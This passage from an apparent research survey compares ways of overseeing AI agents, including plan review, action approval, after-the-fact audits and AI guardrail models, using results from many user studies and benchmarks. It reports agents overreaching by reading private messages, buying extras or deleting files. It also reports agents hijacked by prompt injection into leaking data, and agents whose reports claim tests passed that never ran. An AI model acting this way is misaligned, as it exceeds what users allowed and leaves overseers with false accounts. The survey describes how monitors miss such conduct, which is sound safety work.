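A model can revise a plan badly even when the objection to it is correct. In a separate experiment without human reviewers, He, Kim and colleagues took 200 correct plans and damaged them in known ways to make 1,150 test cases. They gave a model instructions for undoing the damage. For a set of maths problems whose original plans had all worked, the repaired plans produced the right answer 84% of the time if the model rewrote the whole plan, and 55% if it rewrote only the selected part. When the damage was a missing step, the figures were 86% and 13%.

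When the model rewrote the whole plan, it sometimes changed steps unrelated to the instruction, up to about 3% of them for the worst kind of repair. A reviewer who asks for a change should therefore compare the whole new plan with the old one. GPT-4o, which revised the plans, is now an old model. Newer models in the Waypoint experiment put nearly every request into the plan, so this weakness may have shrunk.

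### Errors, dangers and what reviewers have at stake

The plans in these three experiments contained no planted steps that would destroy data, leak a secret or hurt anyone. The worst outcomes were a missed currency trade or a duplicate repair booking, both simulated. Checking whether a plan will accomplish its task is different from checking what else it will do, so the detection rates for mistakes may not apply to dangerous steps. Reviewers could catch dangerous steps more or less often than mistakes. Someone who would miss an absent step may notice the word "delete", but a leak that results from two innocent-looking steps may be harder to notice than any flaw in the currency plan.

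Some experiments test riskier situations, but at a later stage than plan review. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested people's decisions about 18 actions, 7 of which were overreaching. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on screens designed to manipulate users. Eight participants said they switched back and forth between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and often missed actions as a result.

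*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 71 cases in which an agent's code contained a silent defect, and recorded separately whether people looked for problems, recognised the defect and fixed it. People did not always recognise a defect when the evidence revealed it, and in four cases they recognised it but failed to fix it. An experiment on plans could similarly record whether a reviewer read the dangerous step, understood the danger and objected, and whether the revised plan removed the danger. A failure at each stage would call for a different remedy.

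The participants also had little to lose from a bad plan. He and colleagues paid online workers about £8 an hour, plus a bonus of five pence for each high-quality plan and each correct result. The developers who tried Waypoint received €30 and never saw the code that their plans produced. People reviewing a plan for their own payroll would have more reason to read it closely, but they would also have other work to do, no researcher watching, and nobody asking after each plan whether they trusted it. It is unclear whether they would review plans more carefully than the participants did.

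Flaws were also far more common than dangers are likely to be in everyday use. Half of the plans in the errands experiment were flawed. A reviewer who has seen nothing but harmless plans for a month has much less reason to keep looking. Reproducing that situation in a laboratory would be expensive. The number of dangerous plans that people must judge to estimate a detection rate d to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, is roughly

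n = 3.84 × d(1 − d) ÷ m²

For a rate near 60% and a margin of error of 10 percentage points, n is about 92 dangerous plans. If half the plans are dangerous, participants need to review 184 plans, which takes about 15 hours at five minutes each. If one plan in 100 is dangerous, as in the worked example, they need to review 9,200, which takes about 770 hours.

A company whose staff already review plans could get the estimate more cheaply. It could occasionally slip dangerous plans into the normal queue, set its software to refuse to run them, and count how many the reviewers approve. This test, similar to sending mock protocols to ethics boards, would measure how often reviewers catch dangerous plans under their real workload. It would not measure how often real dangers are visible in a plan, because the company has to write each planted danger into the plan.

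## Experiments on checking agents during and after a run

None of the experiments on plan review included a planted dangerous step. Researchers who study checks during or after a run have planted overreach and forbidden outcomes, so their results measure more directly how often people stop an agent from doing something it shouldn't. In one experiment, people who decided on every action still let through about 40% of the overreach. In another, people with an ordinary approval prompt allowed 55% of the unsafe actions. People who reviewed finished work also missed many errors, even with displays designed to help them.

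### One simulated day, three ways of giving permission

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (August 2026), Ting Yan asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through one day. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other 7 were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

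Each participant used one of three designs. With case-by-case approval (34 people), they allowed or refused each of the 18 actions. With model screening (44 people), an AI model let 8 actions run and referred the other 10 to the participant. With advance rules (35 people), participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. The software applied these rules and prompted the participant only where the rule was "ask". Five routine actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

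| Design | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach prompts approved | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case approval | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% | 142 s |
| Model screening | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% | 120 s |
| Advance rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% | 129 s, including writing the rules |

Most required actions went ahead under all three designs. The gap of about 6 points between the first two designs is too small to mean much with so few participants. Participants who decided on every action spent about 8 seconds on each.

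The screening model flagged all 7 overreach actions and only 3 required ones: moving a promotional email to the trash, booking the ride, and deleting a duplicate itinerary. Refusing everything it flagged would have blocked all the overreach but also those three required actions. Giving participants the final decision kept most of the required work but let through 46% of the overreach. They approved it even though they knew that the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure of, which made every prompt a mild warning. A single script of 18 actions doesn't show how well the model would screen other tasks.

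The next table gives the share of prompts that participants approved for each overreach action.

| Overreach action | Case-by-case approval | Model screening | Advance rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
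| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Approving overreach is not always a mistake. Many travellers would be glad to have an assistant confirm their flight, and nearly everyone approved that call. Excluding that call lowers the approval rates to 32%, 40% and 61%. But some approvals contradicted the answers participants had given about similar actions before the simulated day began. In the advance-rules group, 56 prompts concerned an overreach action of a kind that the same person had said the assistant should never take, and participants approved 24 of them.

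### Why rules written in advance stopped the least

Advance rules did worst mainly because most of them deferred the decision until the assistant tried to act. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules (81%), "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The assistant attempted 245 overreach actions in this group. The "never" rules blocked 31 of them and the "allow" rules permitted 15. Participants received prompts for the other 199 and approved 133. They had therefore explicitly approved about nine in ten of the overreach actions that went ahead.

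If participants had approved these prompts at the same 40% rate as the case-by-case group, advance rules would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, about as much as case-by-case approval. The weakness was therefore in how people answered the prompts.

It is unclear why participants who wrote rules approved so much more. Fewer prompts are a poor explanation, because the model-screening group had about as few and approved less. The strictest participants wrote "never" rules, which blocked some actions they would otherwise have refused at a prompt. That raises the approval rate among the remaining prompts, but it can't explain the whole gap, since 60% of all overreach went ahead in this group compared with 40% under case-by-case approval. People who had written rules may have felt that part of the checking was already done, much as inspectors in Cymek's experiment searched less when they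 could see a colleague's marks. Yan's data can't show whether they did. Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, so that feeling didn't indicate how well they were protected.

Choosing "ask" often made sense, because a "never" rule in all four categories would have blocked all 7 overreach actions but also 6 of the 11 required ones, including the ride to the airport. Both actions in the private information category were overreach, so "never" would have blocked no required ones there, yet only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. Participants wrote their rules without knowing what the assistant would propose. Someone reviewing a plan has an advantage here, because they can strike out the deletion of the timesheet and keep the deletion of the duplicate itinerary, provided the agent lists both in its plan.

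Yan first assigned people to the three designs at random, which left only 16 usable participants in the advance-rules group, and then recruited more people for that group alone. The late recruits might have differed from the others, although everyone took part within the same two days. Without them, advance rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval (95% confidence interval 10 to 40), similar to the 20-point difference in the full sample (8 to 32). The gap between advance rules and model screening is less certain, because in the full sample it was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

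### A permitted step that completes a forbidden result

In Yan's experiment, the description of each action made the overreach plain. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied actions that look harmless on their own. In their main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Misleading text in a document causes the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary. But if the reviewer approves it, the auditor receives the raw invoice rows, which the user wanted to withhold.

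A reviewer can recognise the danger only by connecting what the user originally prohibited, what the agent put in the file several steps earlier, and where the file is about to go. An ordinary prompt contains only the file's destination.

The researchers tested four approval screens on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each screen. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions.

| Screen | What the reviewer sees | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
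|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | The action's precise details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | The user's original instructions and all earlier events as well, in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Summary of consequences | The same facts as the full log, with a statement of their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

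In the invoice example, the summary links the attachment to the raw invoice rows and to the auditor who is about to receive it. Reviewers have to decide for themselves whether this breaks the user's rule by checking it against the original instruction at the top of the screen.

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Organising the facts into a summary may have helped further. After adjustment, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe actions with the summary than with the full log, but the 95% credible interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Decisions were about 5 seconds faster with the summary than with the log, but still took about twice as long as with the ordinary prompt. When the danger depended on a chain of steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with either screen. One sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

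Suppose an organisation receives 1,000 approval requests, 10 of them unsafe, and its reviewers perform as these volunteers did. With the ordinary prompt, they would stop 4.5 unsafe actions, refuse about 83 legitimate ones and spend about 4.5 hours deciding. With the summary, they would stop 7.6 unsafe actions, refuse about 140 legitimate ones and spend about 9 hours. Stopping three more unsafe actions would take about 5 more hours and lead to 58 more needless refusals. Real reviewers would probably stop fewer unsafe actions, because half the requests in the experiment were unsafe and because people get used to prompts over months.

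The summary also has to be correct. The researchers wrote software that records the agent's actions and tracks which files derive from which others, without relying on the agent's own account. In a separate test without human reviewers, it caught 107 of 120 violations, missed 7 and reported insufficient evidence for 6. In 240 runs where someone had tried to mislead the agent, the number with a forbidden result fell from 110 to 13 when the software blocked every action that it flagged or could not assess. The number of legitimate tasks completed fell only from 214 to 206, also out of 240. The software caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps when it had a complete record of events, but only 51 when the record was incomplete. Hossain and colleagues did not test whether reviewers notice a wrong summary, and they warn that a confident mistake could make people less careful.

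### Judging a finished run

Software developers do little monitoring while an agent works and rely more on review afterward, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), as cited by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *From Review to Reuse*.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a better display made people more confident even when they missed an agent's errors. In the last of the paper's three studies, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues asked 12 employees of a technology company whether an agent had answered questions correctly. Participants judged half of the answers using an ordinary record of the agent's actions. For the other half, they also had a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. They took an average of 230 seconds to catch a wrong answer with the list and 271 without it. But the published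 figures imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers both with and without the list. On the 11 they missed, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the list and 3.6 without it. With only 12 participants, the size of this effect is very uncertain, and the confidence interval only just excludes zero.

The list's green ticks may have created false confidence. Each requirement got a tick if the agent's record indicated that the agent had met it, even when the record was wrong. In the first of the three studies, one participant believed a log that showed three items in a shopping basket when there were only two.

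People also accepted wrong answers because the agent's steps seemed sensible. In the second study, participants who saw a flowchart of the steps caught 9 of 23 wrong answers, while those who saw the requirements and assumptions caught 15 of 23. The questions differed between displays, so the comparison is rough. The same problem could also affect plan review, because a plan consists almost entirely of steps that are meant to look sensible.

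Wu, Wang and colleagues had better results with a graph of the agent's completed steps. Their 20 participants watched a replay of an agent's run and judged whether it had succeeded. They could always see the chat, the instructions and the output. In half of the sessions, they could also open the graph and inspect the data going into and out of each step. They judged correctly in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph and 7 of 23 without it.

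| Error in the run | Caught without graph | Caught with graph |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions swapped the destinations of two groups of articles | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Instructions left out saving one of three book lists | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Agent accepted a fictional place as being in Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Agent did not filter out customer reviews it had already saved | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

The graph helped most with the first two errors, which concerned the structure of the task. A careful reader could probably have found both in a detailed plan before the agent acted. The other two arose while the agent was working, and even with the graph, participants caught them in only 5 of 12 sessions. Every run in this experiment contained an error, so someone who rejected every run would have scored 100%. The results therefore can't show whether the graph made people better at finding errors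 or only more suspicious.

Participants who looked only at the output judged correctly in 1 of 10 sessions, while those who compared sources, for example by checking the output against the instructions, were right in 17 of 23. One participant saw three CVs in a folder and three entries in the results, and assumed the agent had done the job. People who choose to compare sources may be more careful anyway, so telling everyone to do it might help less than these figures suggest.

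*From Watching to Steering* (2026) reports another small experiment, in which 20 people answered questions about coding agents' records faster and more accurately with a visual display than with the software's ordinary logs. The multiple-choice questions asked what had happened, where an error was or what had caused it. Answering such questions is easier than deciding whether anything went wrong.

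### When the agent writes the report

Auditors often start from the agent's final report, which leaves out most of the work. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared these reports with the software's logs in a collection of 5,851 real coding sessions. A typical session contained 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. On average, the reports referred to about one action in eleven. Some of the claims also had no support in the log. In one session, the agent reported that all tests had passed, although it had only searched the test files and never run them.

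When an agent had followed its plan, its report tended to match what it had done. The further it had departed from the plan, the more the order of steps in its report resembled the plan rather than the log. An auditor who compares the plan with the report may therefore find a match that the agent's actions don't support, and this would be most likely in the sessions that most need checking. The measure is coarse, because it sorts all actions into six broad types and most reports contain only a few claims. It also doesn't show whether the agent meant to mislead anyone.

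Checking the log itself avoids this problem, but logs are long. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models could point people to the parts that matter. They took 100 real coding sessions in which a user had objected to something the agent did, and cut each record off just before the objection. Eight models then had to identify the decision the user should check. In one example, the agent was about to clean up a session in a way that risked deleting data the user wanted to keep.

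The models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34–55% of sessions when they worked from the original record. Software that grouped related events and kept links to the originals raised the range to 37–61%. For three of the models, the average success rate on original records fell from 67% for the shortest third to 42% for the longest third. A person who relied on such a model to choose what to read would miss the relevant evidence in many sessions.

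### Explaining a failure and preventing one

An auditor usually knows that something went wrong, while a monitor has to decide whether anything is wrong before the damage is done. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measured both skills in AI models, using a simulated online shop where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and adjust stock. After a failed run, the researchers restored the shop to an earlier moment, replaced one of the agent's actions with the checking model's suggestion and let the agent continue. They scored each suggestion as follows:

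repair = success rate after the suggested action − success rate after the agent's original action

Each rate comes from five attempts. The subtraction matters because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second try without any help.

When the checking models were shown the whole run and told it had failed, the best of 13 raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. In the live version, the checking model saw only the run so far and had to decide before each irreversible action whether to allow it. It could intervene only once and lost 5 points for doing so. Some runs would have succeeded without intervention, and the model was not told which, so needless interventions could do harm.

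The live test covered five models. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at repairing failures afterward but the weakest live supervisor, scoring 14.5 points lower on the same runs. A small model that anyone can download was one of the two best. An organisation that wants an AI monitor should therefore test it on runs in progress, including successful ones. The agents in this test made honest mistakes and did not try to hide anything, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a model would supervise an agent that does.

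### What later checkers see, and what they can no longer change

The examples from these experiments show how the checks differ. The entries below are judgements about what a careful reviewer could notice, not measured rates.

| What goes wrong | Review of the plan | Approval just before the action | Audit afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never saves one of three lists | Visible as a missing step | Not visible, because no prompt appears for a missing step | Visible, and easy to fix |
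| The agent buys a lounge pass | Visible only if the agent planned it | Visible | Visible, and perhaps refundable |
| The agent permanently deletes a timesheet | Visible only if the agent planned it | Visible | Visible in a log, but only a backup can restore the file |
| The agent accepts a fictional place as real | Not visible | Visible only to someone who checks the CV | The same, but the employer may already have chosen a candidate |
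| The agent sends raw invoice rows to an auditor | Not visible if the agent changes course during the run | Visible only to someone who knows what the file contains | Visible, but the auditor already has the data |

Plan review has the clearest advantage in catching missing steps and badly designed workflows. It is weakest when the danger lies in the details of a later command, as Zhu and Cai point out. With action approval, a refusal stops the action immediately, so enforcement is rarely the main problem. Yan's results suggest that action approval fails mainly because reviewers don't detect harmful actions.

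*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that an audit can come too late to give anyone meaningful control, but software can delay the point after which an action can't be undone. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer drafts, trial runs and recycle bins, so that a person can still reverse a step after seeing its result. This works for a deleted timesheet or an unsent email, but not for invoice rows that have already reached the auditor.

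Irreversible commands may be rare enough for a person to check each one. Of the 355,942 actions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined, 1,148 (0.3%) matched a pattern for commands that do things like delete a whole folder or overwrite shared code. Asking a person to check each one would interrupt about one session in five on average. The true number of irreversible actions is higher, because the pattern did not cover emails, purchases or leaked passwords.

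A written statement of what the user wants can also make later checks more effective. Software built by Hossain and colleagues caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps when it compared actions with the user's original restrictions. Without that comparison, it caught 30, and its false alarms tripled. An approved plan might serve the same purpose if it records limits such as "summary totals only", even when the reviewer found nothing to change. A plan that lists only steps would be less useful, because the forbidden email in the invoice example looks just like the permitted one.

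## Tests of AI models as reviewers of plans

An organisation with too many plans for its staff to read can have a second AI model review them. In the largest test described here that used written plans, a small model trained for the job caught 97% of the risky plans and wrongly flagged about 7% of the harmless ones. Well-known general models either missed many risky plans or flagged nearly everything. Researchers had planted the dangers in that test, so the results are evidence about detection (d), not about how much harm a model reviewer prevents in real work.

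### What the reviewing model reads and returns

*Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2025) introduces Safiron, a model trained to review agents' plans. Safiron reads the user's request, the agent's planned actions and draft reply, a description of the environment, and a list of eight kinds of risk, such as privacy violations and financial loss. Because agents write plans in different formats, another model first converts each plan into a standard list of actions. Safiron then labels the plan harmless or risky, names the kind of risk and gives a short explanation. For the plan to tidy the shared drive, a good answer would be "risky", "unintended or unauthorised actions", and a sentence about the deletions in step 4.

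The software around the reviewer determines what happens after a review. *GuardianAgentBench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that reads the agent's current plan and its proposed next action. The checker can pass the action, block it, or send back feedback so the agent can revise its plan and try again. If the agent runs out of tries, the software permanently blocks the action and alerts a person, who receives the full history. Claude Code's auto mode, which checks actions and not plans, goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

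Both rules bring in a person only after the model flags a problem, so nobody is alerted to a danger that the model approves. A referral also doesn't guarantee a refusal, since people in Yan's experiment approved 46% of the overreach that a screening model had referred to them.

### Planted dangers in 1,672 plans

Huang and colleagues tested Safiron on 1,001 harmless and 671 risky plans. Eight openly available models wrote the harmless plans. A model from the same pool then made a plan risky in one of four ways:

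- It turned a single step into a harmful one.
- It replaced several consecutive steps.
- It abandoned the task partway and did something harmful instead.
- It took a harmful detour, then finished with the original last step.

Three people checked each pair of plans. The researchers kept only the pairs that all three approved, and then removed near-duplicates.

The published results give each reviewer's overall accuracy and the share of risky plans it caught. The share of harmless plans it wrongly flagged follows from those two figures:

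false-alarm rate = 1 − (1,672 × accuracy − 671 × share caught) ÷ 1,001

| Reviewer | Accuracy | Risky plans caught | Harmless plans flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 94.9% | 97.3% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65.2% | 60.2% | 31% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3% | 79.3% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 82.2% | 54% |
| GPT-5 | 42.5% | 99.0% | 95% |
| Approving everything | 59.9% | 0% | 0% |

Two existing safety tools, Llama Guard 3 and LlamaFirewall, scored below 60%, no better than if they had approved every plan. Huang and colleagues caution that neither tool was designed to review plans. Llama Guard, for example, looks for content such as hate speech and violence.

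GPT-5's false alarms may be partly due to the test itself. Under the published prompt, a model has to report "any security or safety risks", and its answer counts as a harmless verdict only if it contains a fixed sentence saying that there are none. If the general models received the same prompt, a model that mentioned a remote risk in a sensible plan would have been scored as raising a false alarm. There might have been far fewer false alarms if the prompt had asked whether the plan was too dangerous to run.

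Safiron had an advantage too, because its training plans contained the same four kinds of alteration as the test. It named the right kind of risk for only 65% of the risky plans it caught, so its explanations could mislead a person who relies on them. A harder test used plans that two people had edited by hand, for two systems in which several agents work together. Safiron's accuracy stayed above 90% on 100 plans for each system. This is encouraging, but the software that generated Safiron's training data had also written the original versions of these plans.

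### Test plans that give the answer away

Dangers planted for a test can leave traces that real ones don't. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, found an extreme case in their own data. They tested whether a reviewer could tell, before an agent started, that it had permissions its task did not need. In one of their six data sources, the needed permission always came first in the list. A rule based only on the order therefore found all 510 unneeded permissions with no false alarms, though it would be useless anywhere else.

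An AI judge scored 0.695 on F1 across all six sources. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of unneeded permissions caught with the share of flags that were correct. Flagging every permission scored 0.601, so the judge did only modestly better.

*SENTRY* (2026) instead used real outcomes to test a statistical model on 203 requests to change computer systems. People write these requests, and a board reviews them before anyone makes the change. The model flagged 22 of the 35 changes that later caused major incidents (63%), compared with about 20% for the questionnaire already in use. It also flagged 18 of the other 168 (11%). These requests are not agent plans, and the model works differently from Safiron, so the gap between 63% and 97% can't be attributed to planted dangers alone. But a reviewer's catch rate on real plans could easily be closer to 63%.

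### Reviewers that check each step

In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested reviewers on 7,188 single actions from recorded agent runs. Their own model, TS-Guard, reads the user's request, everything that has happened so far and the agent's next action. The table shows the share of unsafe actions that each reviewer caught in three sets of runs.

| Set of runs | Safiron | GPT-4o | TS-Guard |
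|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 32% | 96% | 97% |
| ASB | 33% | 60% | 94% |
| AgentDojo | 56% | 100% | 89% |

Safiron did much worse here than on whole plans. *StepGuard* (2026) suggests this is likely because Safiron's training data contain no results from the agent's actions. Many of the dangers in these runs come from prompt injection, where text that the agent reads during the task contains instructions from an attacker. A plan that the agent writes before reading that text can't include the danger.

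The comparison doesn't show that checking steps prevents more harm than reviewing plans, because each specialised model did best on the kind of input it was trained on. TS-Guard's training data even included other parts of ASB. GPT-4o had a perfect score on AgentDojo, but its published accuracy implies that it flagged about 62% of the safe actions.

Mou and colleagues also compared two ways to respond when the reviewer objects. Without protection, attackers got a GPT-4o agent to carry out their instructions in 56.2% of AgentDojo cases. Stopping the agent whenever TS-Guard detected an attack cut this to 1.0%, but the agent completed only 20.8% of users' tasks, down from 26.9%. When the agent instead received TS-Guard's explanation and carried on, attackers succeeded in 1.2% of cases and the agent completed 42.8% of users' tasks. Returning a plan with reasons might likewise preserve more useful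 work than rejecting it.

Tests with newer models suggest that the best way to check an agent differs between models. In *RAIL Guard* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 took unsafe actions least often (2.4%) when the software checked only its text, and more often (6.8%) when the software checked its actions beforehand. GPT-5.2 improved much only when the software checked its actions. Repairing the plan eliminated unsafe actions in tasks involving health records, but system administration and file operations remained the most dangerous tasks and the hardest to make safe.

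Naik and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Their checks rescued 19.9% of failed runs and had a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Most of those failures were wrong or missing actions, such as booking a meeting without checking for conflicts, so the result is better evidence about reliability than about harm.

### Google's planning critic

Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) describes a second agent that criticises and refines plans made by Jules, Google's coding agent, before Jules runs any code. The second agent reviews every plan that doesn't need a person's approval. Google reports "a 9.5% reduction in task failure rates".

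The figure counts failed tasks, not harm. An agent that gives up without changing anything, for example, has failed harmlessly.

The size of the improvement is also unclear, because Google gives neither the original failure rate nor the number of tasks. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 tasks failed before. The critic would prevent 19 of those failures if the 9.5% reduction is relative, or 95 if it is in percentage points. Google also doesn't define failure, describe the comparison, or report how often the critic changes a plan or makes a good one worse. The extra planning time might have helped even without a critic. The figure is a reason to test whether such a critic prevents harm, but it isn't evidence that it does.

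### Error rates at 10,000 plans a day

Small error rates add up when a model reviews thousands of plans. For N plans, of which a share p is dangerous:

dangerous plans missed = N × p × miss rate

false alarms = N × (1 − p) × false-alarm rate

The next table applies five pairs of error rates to 10,000 plans a day, 100 of them dangerous. The share of dangerous plans is invented. The first three pairs of rates come from the test by Huang and colleagues, and the other two come from tests on other material.

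| Source of the error rates | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Dangerous plans missed | False alarms | Share of flagged plans that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safiron, planted dangers | 2.7% | 6.7% | 3 | 660 | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, planted dangers | 20.7% | 49.1% | 21 | 4,860 | 1.6% |
| GPT-5, planted dangers | 1.0% | 95.4% | 1 | 9,440 | 1.0% |
| *SENTRY*, real change requests | 37% | 10.7% | 37 | 1,060 | 6% |
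| Claude Code's auto mode, real actions | 17% | 0.4% | 17 | 40 | 68% |

At Safiron's rates, people would have to read about 760 flagged plans a day. At five minutes each, that would take 63 hours, or a full working day for about eight people, compared with 833 hours to read all 10,000 plans. If only 10 of the 10,000 were dangerous, Safiron would still raise about 670 false alarms, and only one flag in 70 would be correct.

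According to the website gu-log (2026), Anthropic's tests of auto mode found that the first stage of the check missed 6.6% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions. The full check cut the false alarms to 0.4% but missed 17% of the 52 cases. If 100 of every 10,000 plans were dangerous, the full check would raise about 800 fewer false alarms than the first stage alone and miss about 10 more dangerous plans. Whether that is better depends on how much harm the missed plans would do.

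A miss rate measured in one test may be far off in another setting. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test of auto mode on 253 actions in deliberately ambiguous situations. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked and stopped 19.8% of those it should have allowed.

All these miss rates also apply only when the reviewer has the information it needs. If 40 of the 100 dangerous plans leave the danger out, as in the earlier worked example, a reviewer with Safiron's rates would flag those 40 only by accident and would miss about 39 dangerous plans a day instead of 3.

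### Where models outperform people

AI reviewers don't tire over a long session as people do. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 13.6% of sessions, while auto mode, which has a model do the reviewing, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

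Auto mode let through 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those, so adding their judgement to auto mode's would have helped very little. Anthropic sells the product it was testing, and the testers had none of their own files at risk. The study also tested single commands, and people might do better at reviewing a plan. Even so, the gap between the testers and auto mode is large enough to make a tired person a poor substitute for a model on routine approvals.

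Model review is also fast. Huang and colleagues report that Safiron handles 33 plans a second on eight high-end graphics processors, so 10,000 plans would take about five minutes. At that speed, an organisation could have a model review every plan again after each revision, which few would ask their staff to do.

### Errors that the agent and the reviewer share

An agent and its reviewer may overlook the same dangers, much as the two AI judges in Yang's test often missed the same actions. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the rate at which two models make the same error as

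shared error rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If one model errs in 10% of cases and the other in 5%, both err in 0.5% of cases when their errors are independent, and in 5% when the second model errs only where the first does.

To apply this to plans, suppose that an agent overlooks a danger in 10% of its plans and the reviewer would overlook one in 5%. Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.25 between models' text answers. With that correlation, both overlook the danger in 2.1% of plans. The reviewer therefore misses 21% of the dangers that the agent overlooked (2.1 ÷ 10), rather than 5%. A test in which another model plants the dangers could miss this effect entirely, because the planted dangers aren't selected from those the agent overlooked. The example is only a rough guide,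 since Gorbett and colleagues had models judge whether fixed claims were true. They note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges what another has written.

Choosing a reviewer from another model family may not help much. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, pairing different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when they read the activity another way. Each model's accuracy mattered more than its family. A reviewer from the same family can still be too lenient. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same provider or family, because they accepted wrong answers they agreed with.

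Better models won't necessarily stop a reviewer from making the same errors as the planner. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable. More capable models also make fewer errors, so the number of shared errors could still fall.

In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), ten leading models rated an action more favourably when the conversation implied that they had produced it. The bias was much weaker or absent for actions by other models or by people. A team that uses one model as both agent and reviewer should therefore submit the plan for review in a new conversation rather than in the one where the agent wrote it.

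Reviewing a plan in a fresh conversation doesn't help if the plan omits the danger. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a plan can read fluently and still be unsafe. The reviewer needs evidence from outside the plan, like the sandbox reports that sharply reduced needless blocks in the experiment by Wu, Chen and colleagues. Models are well suited to gathering this evidence because they can read far more in five minutes than a person can. For the shared drive plan, a reviewing model with access to the company's systems could search every program's settings for references to files that step 2 would move, and might find one to the payroll spreadsheet.

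## Measurements of how far agents depart from their plans

Removing a dangerous step from a plan doesn't prevent harm if the agent takes that step anyway. Researchers have measured how closely agents follow plans in tens of thousands of runs, with very different results. In one set of tests, agents carried out every step in order in 12% to 68% of runs. In another, at least 91% of the actions sampled from long runs by three newer models fitted the plan. Much of this gap arises because the researchers counted different things. Few of the measurements bear directly on binding (b), because in most of them nobody had reviewed the plan. The Waypoint experiment, which traced reviewers' requests into the finished code, is an exception.

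### One plan in eight versions

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that fixes bugs in real software projects. The runs used four models: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. SWE-agent's standard instructions contain a four-phase plan: find the faulty code, write a test that reproduces the bug, change the code, and test the change.

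Their compliance score combines three measures, none of which can exceed 1:

- c (coverage) is the share of the plan's phases that occur in the run.
- o (order) is the share of the plan's phases that first occur in the right relative order.
- f (fidelity) is the number of phases in the plan, divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run together. It falls when the agent adds phases of its own.

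compliance = (c × o × f)^(1/3)

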